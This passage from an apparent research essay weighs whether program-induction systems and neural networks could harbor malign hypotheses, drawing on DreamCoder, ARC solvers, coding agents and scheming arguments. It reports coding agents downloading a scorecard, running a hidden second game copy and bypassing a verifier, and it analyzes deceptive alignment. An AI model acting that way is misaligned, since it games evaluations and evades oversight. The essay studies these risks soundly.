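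The intended hypothesis could also be the slower one, because it computes every star in our universe, while agents in a small universe might predict the camera using shortcuts. A time limit between the two running times would then admit the agents' hypothesis and exclude the intended one. Which of these cases applies depends on running times as well as program lengths, and Xu, Christiano and Cohen's estimates in bits cover only the lengths.

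## How far the argument applies to program-induction systems in use

Program induction means learning by searching for a program that reproduces the data. Solomonoff induction considers every program at once. Practical systems consider far fewer, stop after minutes or days, and usually keep only the best program they find. But many of them still prefer short programs, so a short program containing simulated agents could in principle do well in them too.

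### How such a system works

Most of these systems follow a similar procedure:

1. Their designers choose a *domain-specific language*, a small programming language for one class of tasks. A language for editing lists might have 30 basic operations, or *primitives*, such as "take the first item" and "add two numbers".
2. The language comes with a description-length prior, so longer programs are less probable.
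3. A search proposes programs and runs them on a few examples of inputs and correct outputs.
4. A score adds the bits needed to write down the program to the bits needed to correct its errors.
5. Some systems also build a library. When the same piece of code keeps turning up in solutions, they name it and add it to the language.

Suppose each step, or *node*, of a program is equally likely to be any of the 30 primitives. A node then takes log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, to encode, and a 20-node program takes about 98 bits. If ten solutions contain the same six-node fragment, the copies take about 294 bits in total. Defining the fragment once and calling it ten times takes about 79 bits, so adding it to the library saves about 215 bits. Every other node then takes slightly more bits, because there are now 31 primitives.

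Sterkenburg proves a bound on total loss for a weighted average of all the hypotheses, so a system that keeps only one program gives up that guarantee. Keeping one program also changes how much influence simulated agents could gain. In an average, agents with 10% of the weight shift every prediction a little. If the system keeps only the best-scoring program, agents control every prediction if that program simulates them and none otherwise.

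### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that carries out all five steps and works in cycles. While "awake", it tries to solve a batch of tasks. A neural network estimates from each task's examples which primitives the solution will need, and the system tests programs in decreasing order of the probability the network gives them. It keeps up to five solutions per task.

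Two "sleep" phases follow. In the first, DreamCoder rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms, looks for fragments they share, and adds to its library those that most reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions. In the second, it trains the network on its past solutions and on random programs made from the library.

One task was to sort a list of numbers. DreamCoder first learned a routine for filtering a list, then used it to find the largest number, and then used that to find the n-th largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. This solution has five function calls, and the search found it in under 10 minutes. The same solution has 32 calls when written in the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find it.

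Given 10 minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, it started with a few operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, plus *recursion*, which lets a program repeat a step any number of times by calling itself. It learned to solve all 20 introductory programming tasks, but took about five days on 64 processors.

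### Two description-length solvers for ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

Ferré (2025), in *MADIL*, solves them with a language of *patterns* and functions. A pattern splits a grid into parts, such as a background color and a list of objects, and can also put the parts back together. The search begins with a program that explains nothing. It repeatedly replaces an unknown part with a pattern or a formula, choosing the change that shortens the total description most. For a program M and examples E, the basic score is:

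L(M) + 100 · L(E | M)

The factor of 100 is used because a few examples have to represent all the grids the rule might apply to. It also greatly reduces the penalty on long programs, justifying up to 100 extra bits of program for each additional bit of data explained. In Solomonoff induction, adding 100 bits to explain one more bit of data would divide a program's weight by 2^99. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023), a forerunner, included in L(E | M) the bits needed to specify which cells a program gets wrong.

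With 180 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor, MADIL considered an average of 177 programs. It found programs that fit all the examples for 69 of 400 public evaluation puzzles, and 57 of those programs also got every test grid right. These 57 programs had 3 to 46 symbols, with an average of 15. MADIL scored 7% on the private competition puzzles.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) replaces the search over programs with a calculation that a neural network can do. Its system, CompressARC, uses a fixed template program with blanks. The program generates random numbers, passes them through a small network, and samples a color for each cell from the network's output. To make it print a particular puzzle, you fill the blanks with the network's weights and two *seeds*, numbers that determine what the random generators produce. The seeds get longer as the program has to steer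 the generators more.

Finding the shortest seeds directly would take far too long, so CompressARC estimates their expected lengths and adjusts the network by gradient descent to reduce those lengths. Its loss has one term for each seed and treats the length of the rest of the program, including the network's 76,000 weights, as a constant. The loss therefore measures only part of the description length.

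CompressARC trains from scratch on each puzzle, using only that puzzle. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in about 20 minutes each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's technical report, notes that it ran on a single consumer graphics card and did no branching search.

### Programs that language models write

More recent systems often use a large language model to write the program. The result is usually a *world model*, a program that predicts what will happen next in an environment such as a video game.

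Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small Python programs, called experts. One might predict that the player dies on touching a skull, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left. PoE-World multiplies the experts' predictions together, each raised to a power θ that serves as its weight:

p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ · p₂(next)^θ₂ · …

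PoE-World chooses the weights that make the recorded game most probable and deletes experts whose weights are too low. This objective has no term for program length. The finished model of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines, although PoE-World started from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. A planner using this model reached the first key and scored 100 points, while a standard reinforcement-learning method scored zero after 20 million steps.

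Several later systems extend this approach. *One Life to Learn* (2025) infers the laws of environments that involve chance, without a demonstration or a goal. *CASSANDRA* (2026) argues that both earlier systems can represent only limited kinds of randomness, and adds a step in which a language model proposes what causes what. *Mind-Studio* (2026) has a language model write one complete game program from selected moments of play, and scores 48.7% on a prediction measure where PoE-World scores 0.3%.

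Programs like these can be very cheap. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model wrote game programs that correctly predicted every tested move in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. A planner using the Connect Four program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly. All the paper's experiments cost about $2 in total.

The most capable systems give the whole job to a coding agent, a language model that can write files and run programs by itself. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested one on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover. The agent keeps a Python model of the game and checks it by replaying everything it has seen. It is regularly prompted to simplify the code by replacing special cases with general rules. Rodionov uses these prompts as a practical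 substitute for a description-length score.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games, sometimes taking about 48 hours on one game. Two months later, Rodionov (2026) reported in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that a similar agent using GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level. A version that kept only written notes and was not required to maintain a program also completed every level at the highest effort setting, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

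### How far a search can reach

Suppose a system tests a trillion programs in its language of 30 primitives. A trillion is about 2^40, so a blind search of this size covers programs of up to about 40 bits, which includes every program of up to eight nodes. The 20-node program takes 98 bits to specify, so reaching it would take about 3 × 10^17 times as many tests.

Xu's central estimate for a universe with agents in it is 128 bits, which is 88 bits more than the search can reach, so the search would have to be 3 × 10^26 times larger. Even at the bottom of Xu's range, 80 bits, it would have to be a trillion times larger. These comparisons are optimistic because they assume Xu's figures apply to whatever language the system uses.

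Real budgets have been smaller. Ellis and colleagues ran plain enumeration as a baseline for 24 hours per task, testing up to 400 million programs (about 29 bits of search). At that rate, testing 2^128 programs would take about 2 × 10^27 years.

Running time makes this much worse. The baseline spent about a fifth of a millisecond per program. At a billion operations per second, that allows about 200,000 operations, roughly enough to update a 450-by-450 Game of Life grid once. If a universe needs 10^30 steps to produce agents who print the data, even the FAST algorithm from the previous section would need about 3 × 10^68 steps to run that universe's program that far.

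However, a guided search can find much longer programs than a blind one. At the baseline's speed, the 10^72 years that Ellis and colleagues give for the sorting program correspond to about 276 bits. That is more than twice Xu's estimate, yet DreamCoder found the program in under 10 minutes. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021), another forerunner of MADIL, gives a puzzle solution that takes 127.4 bits, which is even closer to Xu's estimate.

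Both searches succeeded because the solution had useful parts. A routine that finds the largest number in a list solves some tasks by itself, so DreamCoder could learn it before learning to sort. MADIL gets a reward for each pattern that shortens the description. Its successful searches averaged about 11 steps. If it evaluates 100 changes at each of 11 steps and keeps the best each time, it evaluates 1,100 programs, while trying every sequence of changes would take 10^22 evaluations.

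A universe with agents offers almost no such rewards. The Game of Life produces useless output if either the starting pattern or the output rule is wrong. Only the complete program predicts our data, and only after running for an enormous time. MADIL already fails on a mild version of this problem. Ferré examined 62 training puzzles that MADIL should have been able to solve but didn't, and in 21 of them the path to the solution included a step that made the description longer before it got shorter.

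A library could somewhat reduce the number of bits needed. Some grid puzzles have rules like those of the Game of Life, so a system might learn that rule as a routine. Xu estimates that the rule takes 48 of the 128 bits; as a library routine it would take about 6. Practice on puzzles would not shorten the other 80 bits, which specify the starting pattern and the output rule. The total would still be 86 bits, 46 more than a trillion tests can cover.

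A language model changes the search more radically. It can write the Game of Life from memory and produce thousands of lines of working code, far more than 128 bits. But to write down a universe with agents, it would need a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and nobody knows of one.

### Checking the argument's conditions

Christiano's argument applies to one of these systems only if several conditions hold at once. The system's language must be able to express a program that simulates a universe, its search must be able to find that program, and it must let the program run long enough for agents to evolve. The data must be long and specific enough for the agents to work out who is making the prediction, and that person's decisions must be worth influencing.

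| Condition | DreamCoder | MADIL | CompressARC | PoE-World | Rodionov's agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language can express a universe | Yes, when it includes recursion | No | No | Yes, in principle | Yes |
| Enough running time | No | No | No | No | No |
| Search could find the program | No | No | No | No known route | No known route |
| Long data stream that identifies the predictor | No | No | No | No | No |
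| Decisions worth influencing | No | No | No | No | No |

These entries are inferences from the systems' designs. Nobody is known to have found simulated agents in a program that any of them produced.

MADIL's language has functions for adding small numbers and reflecting grids, but none that repeats a step an unlimited number of times. CompressARC's network runs its core layers four times and stops. Liao and Gu say they would have preferred a more general network with a memory, closer to an ordinary computer, but such a network is hard to train by gradient descent. In older systems, a more general language makes search harder because its operations are more basic and programs get longer. Language models largely remove this trade-off, since they write general-purpose Python easily.

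**Running time.** None of these systems comes close to meeting this condition. If one of Rodionov's 48-hour runs did nothing except run a single program at a billion operations per second, it would perform about 1.7 × 10^14 operations, enough to update a Game of Life grid with a million cells on each side about 170 times. Planning leaves even less time for each run of the world model, because a planner may have to run it thousands of times before each move. Bigger computers would help, but 10^30 steps is about 6 × 10^15 times as many as the 48-hour run could perform.

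Program searches lack a way to reward partial progress toward a universe with agents, which they would need in order to find one. A project that deliberately evolved artificial life inside simple worlds could provide it. A search could then start from worlds that already contained something like agents, and a library might store a promising world as a single routine that programs could call using a few bits.

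**The data stream.** DreamCoder's list tasks have 15 examples each. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* counts each example ten times; counted once, the grids in its puzzle contain only about 1,240 bits. Nothing in the grids indicates who will use the answer. Rodionov's agents start each game with an empty workspace and no memory of earlier games. A system that kept a single program to predict everything a robot's camera saw over several years would satisfy this condition.

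The argument also requires that the system be used for decisions outsiders want to influence. The experiments involve puzzles, simple programming tasks and old video games, which nobody outside would have much reason to influence. Program induction has everyday uses, such as the Microsoft Excel feature that fills in a column after a few examples, but each answer matters little and the user can see it at once. The condition would hold for a world model that a government or a large company used to choose between plans it couldn't reverse.

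A coding agent that maintained one model of its real surroundings for years, and whose users acted on its forecasts, would satisfy three of the five conditions. The other two, running time and search, are the hardest to meet, given the arithmetic. If either is unmet, the argument fails for that agent, because a program that the agent never finds or never finishes running can't influence its predictions.

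### Risks that don't need a simulated universe

The weakness behind the malign-hypothesis argument doesn't depend on simulated agents. Any program that fits past data can still predict the future wrongly, and the system chooses among such programs according to its inductive bias. If a language model proposes the programs, that bias comes largely from the model.

The altered program from an earlier section, which flips every bit after a certain point, carries a penalty of about 30 bits under a description-length prior. A language model may assign very different probabilities. If it writes the altered version once for every hundred times it writes the unaltered one, the penalty is less than 7 bits. Testing on past data can't correct this, because both versions pass.

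PoE-World shows how such code could survive. When an expert's condition isn't met, the expert gives every outcome the same probability, so multiplying by it changes nothing once the results are rescaled to add up to one. If the condition is never met in the recorded game, the expert's weight doesn't affect how well the model fits, and the fitting procedure leaves it unchanged. The expert then stays in the model unless its starting weight is low enough for deletion.

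Suppose an ordinary expert gives a 90% chance that a ladder will hold, and a dormant one gives a 99% chance that it will break when the player carries a certain object. If both have a weight of 1, the first time this happens the combined model gives a 92% chance of breaking:

0.10 × 0.99 / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.92

The system can correct the weights only after it has made the error. This is an inference from the formula, and it doesn't depend on malign intent. A language model could write a wrong rule for this game by carrying over what it had learned about a similar one.

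A coding agent can also do things its designers didn't intend. While checking older runs, Rodionov found that one agent appeared to have downloaded a scorecard or related material about the game it was playing. Another seemed to have started a second copy of the game to try moves without having them counted. Neither case involved a malign hypothesis, since no program made false predictions on behalf of anyone inside it. But the agents were looking for ways to win beyond modeling the game. Rodionov then blocked these routes and discarded the results from the old setup.

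The checks in these systems also depend partly on the agent's cooperation. Rodionov's first system prompted the agent to run its plans through a program that compared each prediction with the result, but the agent could bypass it. In the later study, the controller didn't enforce use of the verifier programs. A separate process that ran the checks automatically would be safer, but it would still cover only situations that had already occurred.

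A program can also rely on a learned model. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent writes and updates the code that tracks the state of a virtual world, and a neural network turns that state into video. If a description-length language included such a network among its 30 primitives, calling it would add 4.9 bits to a program's length, the same as calling addition. Writing out even a network as small as CompressARC's would add over a million bits at 16 bits per weight. As a primitive, the network would bring any preferences it had learned into the program while adding almost nothing to its length, as with exec in Xu's python^10.

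### Whether reading the program would reveal the problem

People often give legibility as a reason to prefer programs to neural networks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models, says that code can be inspected, replayed and verified independently of the language model that wrote it. Replaying wouldn't catch a malign hypothesis, which matches past data by design. As Rodionov points out, passing the replay test shows only that a program agrees with the recorded moves. Whether legibility helps against malign hypotheses therefore depends on what a person could learn from inspecting the code.

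A person could learn nearly everything about a MADIL program by reading it. The programs have about 15 symbols, and their patterns have names such as "background color" and "symmetry". Ferré read the programs for 21 training puzzles on which MADIL fit the examples but got a test grid wrong. Most of the errors came from formulas that happened to give the right answers on the examples, and Ferré says these formulas look contrived. These were ordinary mistakes, but they show that reading a program can reveal that it fits the examples for the wrong reasons.

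A short program can still be hard to read. DreamCoder's sorting program is easy to read as five calls to named routines, but only for someone who already understands those routines, which form a library several layers deep. Ellis and colleagues call the 32-call version "cryptic". The shortest programs for the Game of Life are unreadable to anyone who doesn't know the languages they are written in.

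Suppose a system did find the program in Xu's example. A reader who understood the language would see the grid rule, the starting pattern, a very long loop and the sampling rule, but nothing about agents or deception. The reader could learn about those only by running the program and studying what grew inside it, which could be as hard as studying life on another planet.

But the reader wouldn't have to understand the agents to reject the program. A benign solution to a puzzle about recoloring boxes shouldn't need to run a cellular automaton for 10^20 steps. The reader could exclude this program by rejecting any long computation that nobody can connect to the task, and a time limit would exclude it without a reader. The reader's rule would work less well for forecasting the weather or an economy, where a benign program might also simulate a large world for a long time.

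Interpreters would make inspection harder. A program might consist of a short, familiar interpreter and a block of data that is itself another program. You would learn little from reading the interpreter, and the data could look like random numbers. The starting pattern in a Game of Life universe can hide a program in the same way.

Length is a more likely obstacle to checking the programs that language models write. Someone who checked 200 lines an hour would need 20 hours for PoE-World's model of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They could read each expert separately and list those whose conditions were never met in the recorded game, and this list would include the dormant ladder rule. But they would still have to work out what happens when several experts apply at once.

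Simplification should help by removing code that no observation requires. In Rodionov's later study, adding simplification prompts improved the score in three of four settings. But the agent that writes the code also simplifies it, so simplification wouldn't be an independent check on an agent trying to keep a particular line. The written-notes version completed every public level, so an agent may do equally well without maintaining a program for anyone to inspect.

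CompressARC falls between a program and a network. Liao and Gu examined what it had learned about a puzzle in which a box's color depends on its position. After training, only four of the 18 blocks of numbers in the system's random input carried any information. Those four recorded where the dividing lines were and which color went with each direction. This analysis explains a good deal about the solution to one puzzle, but it covers only the input, and the network's 76,000 weights also help determine the program's output.

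## How networks trained by gradient descent compare

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly changes all of them slightly, in the direction that most reduces the network's errors on examples. It does not list programs or measure their length. Even so, networks often behave as though they were biased toward simple hypotheses, and several researchers have compared them with Solomonoff induction.

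### What plays the part of a prior

The number of bits needed to write down the weights can't be the prior, because every network of a given design has the same number of weights, whatever it computes. The weights can also take up far more space than the data they compress. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, report that Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, can compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 83 megabytes. If the weights count too, the total is about 140 times the size of the original file, so the model would do worse than any ordinary file compressor under a two-part code for that file alone.

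Functions differ in how many settings of the weights produce them. Suppose the weights of a tiny network hold 100 bits. If a function requires particular values for 10 of those bits and the rest can take any value, a random draw produces it with probability 2^(−10). A function that requires particular values for 40 bits has probability 2^(−40). Short programs get more probability than long ones in the same way, because more strings of a given length consist of a short program followed by padding.

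A network's *architecture*, the arrangement of its layers and connections, determines which function each setting of the weights produces. Its *initialization*, the rule for drawing the starting weights, determines how likely each setting is before training. Together they define a prior over functions. Training can add further bias, because gradient descent moves in small steps and may reach some settings more easily than others that fit the data equally well.

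### Measuring the simplicity bias

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this kind of prior on a very small problem. Their network takes seven bits as input and outputs 0 or 1. A function is therefore a table of 128 outputs, one for each possible input, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible tables. They drew random weights 100 million times for a network with 10 layers of 40 units and recorded the table each draw produced. They scored each table's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on a common file compression method and gives low scores to tables with repeated patterns.

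With ordinary starting weights, the probability that an untrained network computed a given table fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the table's complexity score. The number of tables with score K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two trends cancel, and the network's table is about equally likely to have any complexity score. A table chosen uniformly at random would nearly always have a score close to the maximum.

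Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. The simplest tables were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average table, but complex tables are so much more numerous that the network usually produced one of them. Even a small weakening of the bias can have this effect. If probability fell as 2^(−0.9K), the tables with a score of 120 would together be about 1,000 times as probable as those with a score of 20.

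They then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 tables fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the test half. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks did much better than chance and significantly better than the weakly biased ones. Both kinds did poorly on very complex targets. Over 1,000 starting points, the strongly biased networks most often settled on a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones usually settled on a more complex one.

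To find out how much gradient descent contributed, Mingard and colleagues calculated what a Bayesian with the same prior would conclude. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the prior by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training data. This calculation predicted the main trends in the trained networks' complexity for different targets and amounts of data. For these networks, gradient descent gives roughly the same results as drawing random sets of weights until one fits the training data.

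The evidence from larger problems is less direct. Networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs also did worse when they had more layers or more widely spread starting weights. For the digits, the team also found that more widely spread starting weights made complex functions more probable before training, but they used a different complexity measure and the networks were too big for the full Bayesian calculation. They present the bias as an explanation of why large networks generalize at all, and think that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases introduced by training.

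### What the measured bias rewards

The Lempel-Ziv score depends only on a table's answers, not on the shortest program that could compute them. A short pseudorandom number generator can print a string that a Lempel-Ziv compressor can hardly shorten. The universal prior gives that string a lot of weight because its program is short, but its Lempel-Ziv score is about as high as that of a record of coin flips.

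This difference matters for malign hypotheses. Suppose the correct table has a simple pattern, and simulated agents want to change one of its 128 answers. Under the universal prior, the change doesn't make their program any longer, because the agents choose it themselves and the program doesn't have to specify it. A compressor has to record the exception's position, which takes about 7 bits. A network whose prior followed the compressor exactly would therefore favor the correct table by at least 128 to 1, however short the agents' program was. This is an inference from the measure, and nobody has tested it on malign hypotheses. Mingard and colleagues say that other complexity measures give similar results, but any computable measure must miss some short programs.

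They suggest that Solomonoff induction may help to explain deep learning, since both exponentially favor simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg doubts this. For any predictor that runs on a computer, one can design a universal machine that runs only that predictor when program length and running time are suitably limited. Every such predictor is therefore a bounded approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine, so we learn nothing about what a network will predict by calling it an approximation.

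Sterkenburg accepts that the match between a network's prior and a compression algorithm could be significant, but sees it as a starting point. Researchers still have to find out which kinds of data suit this bias. The objection also means that a network doesn't inherit malign hypotheses just because it can be described as approximate Solomonoff induction, since its own bias would have to favor them.

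In a 2022 post, Cleo Nardo treated language models as approximate Solomonoff predictors. If they are, models that predict better could be more dangerous, because a closer approximation to Solomonoff induction might also reproduce more of its malign behavior. This depends on where the approximation is close.

### Training a network on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the output of randomly chosen programs. If the programs are generated by coin flips and have no time limit, their outputs are samples from the universal prior, and a network that predicted them as well as possible would be carrying out Solomonoff induction. The team used a programming language with seven instructions, gave each program 200 memory cells, stopped it after 1,000 steps, and cut off its output at 256 symbols.

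They compared five network designs in three sizes each. Larger networks generally predicted better, and all of them beat a loose benchmark based on the lengths of the programs that generated the data. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also became slightly more accurate on 15 unrelated tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In a separate experiment, they trained networks on simpler random sources whose exact Bayesian prediction is known, and the largest Transformers matched it almost perfectly.

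None of this training data could have contained simulated agents. Each network was trained on about 64 million sequences (500,000 batches of 128). Xu's central estimate is that coin flips have a 2^(−128) chance of producing a program for a universe with agents, or about one in 3 × 10^38 samples. Such a program would also have had only 1,000 steps to run.

The 2026 review by Genewein and colleagues updates this work and is more explicit about the limits. Even very large Transformers can't run every algorithm, because their fixed context window limits how much text they can take into account. The match with Bayesian prediction also holds only for data like the training data. The Transformers trained on 256-symbol sequences failed badly when they had to continue to 1,024 symbols, while the exact algorithm had no difficulty. On certain data, a Bayesian predictor's current forecast equals the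 expected value of its later forecasts. The review describes a test in which large language models systematically violated this property.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much damage a small approximation error can do. Let η be the extra log loss that a network suffers compared with the ideal mixture, averaged over the data the mixture generates. Let w be the prior weight of one particular source of data. The network's total squared error on that source is at most

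1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

The first term is the usual guarantee, and the second accounts for the approximation. If η is 0.01 bits and w is 2^(−30), the first term is 30 and the second is about 10.7 million. However, the extra squared error averaged over all sources, weighted by their prior weights, is at most 0.69η, or about 0.007.

To show that the large term can't be avoided, Li and Teng take a data stream whose opening has a very small probability q. They replace the ideal predictor's first N predictions after that opening with coin flips. This adds at most q × N bits to the average loss, so if q is 2^(−30), they can replace 10.7 million predictions and add at most 0.01 bits.

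Pivotal decisions are likely to be rare in training data, so a network whose average loss is within 0.01 bits of the ideal predictor's could still behave differently from it on those decisions. The network might not copy a malign predictor's betrayal, but it could make a disastrous error even if the ideal predictor were honest. Its behavior would depend on how it generalizes from other situations, and low average loss is very weak evidence about that.

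As a remedy, Li and Teng also suggest that designers devote a fraction λ of training to an important family of rare tasks. The term η/w then becomes roughly η/λ for the average task in that family. With λ at 1% and η still at 0.01, the term falls from 10.7 million to about 1. But the designers have to recognize the important tasks beforehand, and people who doubt that error bounds give safety expect that to be difficult.

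### Computation, search and unreadable weights

A Transformer uses a fixed amount of computation for each token, a word or piece of a word. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight, so a model with a trillion weights performs about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. Simulating a universe that takes 10^30 steps to produce agents would require 5 × 10^17 times as many operations.

The steps also have to happen in order, and a network has a limited number of layers. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a network might need up to s layers to reproduce a program that runs for s steps, although it can sometimes take shortcuts. For example, Transformers can simulate T steps of some simple machines with a number of layers proportional to log T. The Game of Life probably has no comparable shortcut that works in general, because patterns on its grid can run any program.

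This limit greatly lowers the hazard from simulated universes. The limit is looser when a model reasons at length in text, because the model can build on the tokens it has already written. A million tokens of reasoning would give the trillion-weight model about 2 × 10^18 operations, still 500 billion times too few for the universe in the example. But a model can reason about what simulators might want without running their universe. Vanessa Kosoy thinks neural networks are vulnerable for this reason, and longer reasoning raises the hazard by making such arguments possible. People can at least read the text, though it may leave out some of what influenced the answer.

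Gradient descent also searches very differently from Solomonoff induction. It improves a single set of weights through local changes, so, like the program searches in the last section, it gains nothing from a partly built simulation of a universe. This further reduces the risk from hypotheses that simulate universes.

Local search may offer little protection against agents that don't come from a simulated universe. A network that plans slightly better may predict or act slightly better, so training can develop planning gradually. Genewein and colleagues describe a Transformer with 270 million weights that learned to play strong chess by imitating a chess engine's evaluations, without explicit search during play. In a related chess network, researchers found internal signals that represent future board positions. These results make it plausible that gradient descent can produce networks that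 do something like search, though there is no sign that chess networks have goals outside the game.

Nobody can read a network's weights as a program and spot a suspicious loop, as a reader could in Xu's example. The network's calculations aren't labeled, and a trillion weights are far too many to check by hand. People are therefore less likely to notice a harmful mechanism before it acts. Researchers can still study parts of a network, as the chess work shows, but finding one mechanism doesn't rule out others.

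### A better learner inside the network

In 2020 Christiano argued in two posts that networks could have the same basic problem as the universal prior. He pointed out that a very broad prior can contain a belief either as a program that expresses it directly or as a program that acts as another prior and reaches the belief by reasoning. His example of the second was a clumsy language like Xu's python^10.

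An intelligent agent can improve on a prior over random programs before seeing any data. For instance, it can ignore hypotheses under which it wouldn't exist or its choices wouldn't matter. If describing such an agent takes few bits compared with the number its better prior saves, predictions from the original prior will end up relying on the agent. Christiano thought this was also likely in practice if people used a broad prior to answer informal questions in ordinary language.

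Part of this prediction has come true for networks. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Genewein and colleagues explain why training should produce this ability. If the training data come from many different tasks, the best predictor has to infer which task it is facing. Gradient descent has therefore found another learner that can adapt much faster than gradient descent itself. This supports Christiano's claim about better learners, but a learner can predict the next word without having goals of its own.

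Christiano worried that such a learner might generalize well only on questions that people can check, which would favor systems with simple goals over those trying to do what people want. He also worried that it might predict well because that served an unrelated goal, and stop predicting well once nobody could check its predictions. He was unsure how serious either problem would be in practice, but saw "a reasonable chance" of trouble.

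His preferred solution was to give the system a better prior from the start, so that no inner learner could outperform it. Suppose all the huskies in a set of training photographs are standing on snow, while some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. A network might learn that a white lower half means "husky". People would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog, even if they had never heard of huskies. Christiano proposed using their judgment as follows:

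1. Search for a written body of knowledge that people find plausible and that helps them predict the training data.
2. Have people use it to answer a random sample of the new questions.
3. Train a network to imitate those answers, and let it answer the rest.

The network then only has to generalize from a random sample to other questions of the same kind, so its own prior matters much less. But for a large dataset, the written knowledge would be too long for anybody to read. People would need AI systems to help them judge it, and they would have to trust that help. One reviewer of the posts thought that methods for preventing learned systems from having the wrong goals might also solve the problem of unsafe priors, making a humanlike prior unnecessary.

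Hubinger and colleagues had described those wrong goals in a 2019 paper on *learned optimization*. (Vlad Mikulik, one of its authors, had restated the malign prior argument the year before.) They considered a network that itself searches for actions or answers that score well on some internal objective. Training selects the network for its performance, so its internal objective may differ from the designers' objective as long as it produces good results on the training data.

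The most worrying case in the paper is *deceptive alignment*, in which the learned optimizer performs well to avoid being changed. For this to happen, its goal must extend beyond the current training example, it must know what training rewards and that training may modify it, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Like a malign hypothesis, it would predict or act well until behaving differently served its goal. But it doesn't depend on another universe, and it could learn about its trainers from ordinary text.

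The two problems can still be different in kind, and a network could avoid one and still have the other. In an online exchange, one participant argued that if ideal prediction means Bayesian inference with a malign prior, even a learner that reached the best possible loss would be unsafe. In that case the problem would be the objective people had chosen. A learned optimizer is a problem with what the search found, so a better search or a different starting point might avoid it.

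### Whether counting goals shows anything

One argument for expecting deceptive alignment is that very many goals would give a capable system a reason to behave well during training, while few goals match what the designers want. In a 2023 report on such "scheming", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a loose version of this counting argument seriously. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train goal-directed systems capable of it.

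Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that counting arguments of this kind provide no evidence. The same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize, because functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere vastly outnumber those that succeed. In the small Boolean networks, for example, about 2 × 10^19 tables fit the training half, and nearly all of them perform at about chance on the rest, yet networks with a strong simplicity bias do much better on simple targets. To draw a conclusion from a count, one has to know how likely training is to produce each possibility.

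This objection defeats a count that gives every function or goal equal weight. Hubinger answered that he meant a count over programs, weighted by their simplicity. Such a count correctly predicts that networks generalize, because programs that memorize the training data and fail elsewhere are long. Whether it also predicts scheming depends on the description lengths of programs that scheme and programs that don't.

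Suppose the designers' goal takes 30 bits to specify, and each of 1,000 goals that would lead to scheming takes 35. Each of the 1,000 has 1/32 of the weight of the designers' goal, so together they outweigh it by about 31 to 1. If each takes 45 bits instead, the designers' goal outweighs them by about 33 to 1. The number of goals matters, but adding 10 bits to the length of each reverses the result.

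Carlsmith also considered the argument that schemers should be simpler than honest systems. A schemer performs well only as a means to something else, so it can have almost any goal, including a very simple one, whereas an honest system needs the goal its designers intended. But a schemer still has to represent the designers' goal to imitate an honest system. It saves at most the difference in bits between pointing to that goal and pointing to another concept it already has, which Carlsmith thought was probably small. It also has to use computation to work out when to behave well, as in the dispute about the smallest circuits.

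A small saving in description length can still matter. Pointing to one of a million concepts takes about 20 bits, a tiny amount in a network with a trillion weights. But if the network's prior fell as 2^(−K), saving those 20 bits would make a goal a million times as probable. As with Xu's megabyte, the effect depends on the number of bits saved, not on their share of the total length. The saving is harmless only if gradient descent is insensitive to such small differences, if the extra computation outweighs it, or if the path of training favors the designers' goal for other reasons.

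The experiments by Mingard and colleagues can't settle this, because the functions they studied have no goals and they compared only broad trends in complexity. Nobody has measured a large language model's prior finely enough to detect a 20-bit difference between goals. Belrose and Pope would also question whether a network contains a separate "goal" whose length one could compare. There is therefore no reliable estimate for either Carlsmith's saving or the counting argument.

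None of this dispute depends on simulated universes, and nobody is known to have traced a trained network's misbehavior to one.

### The conditions in four cases

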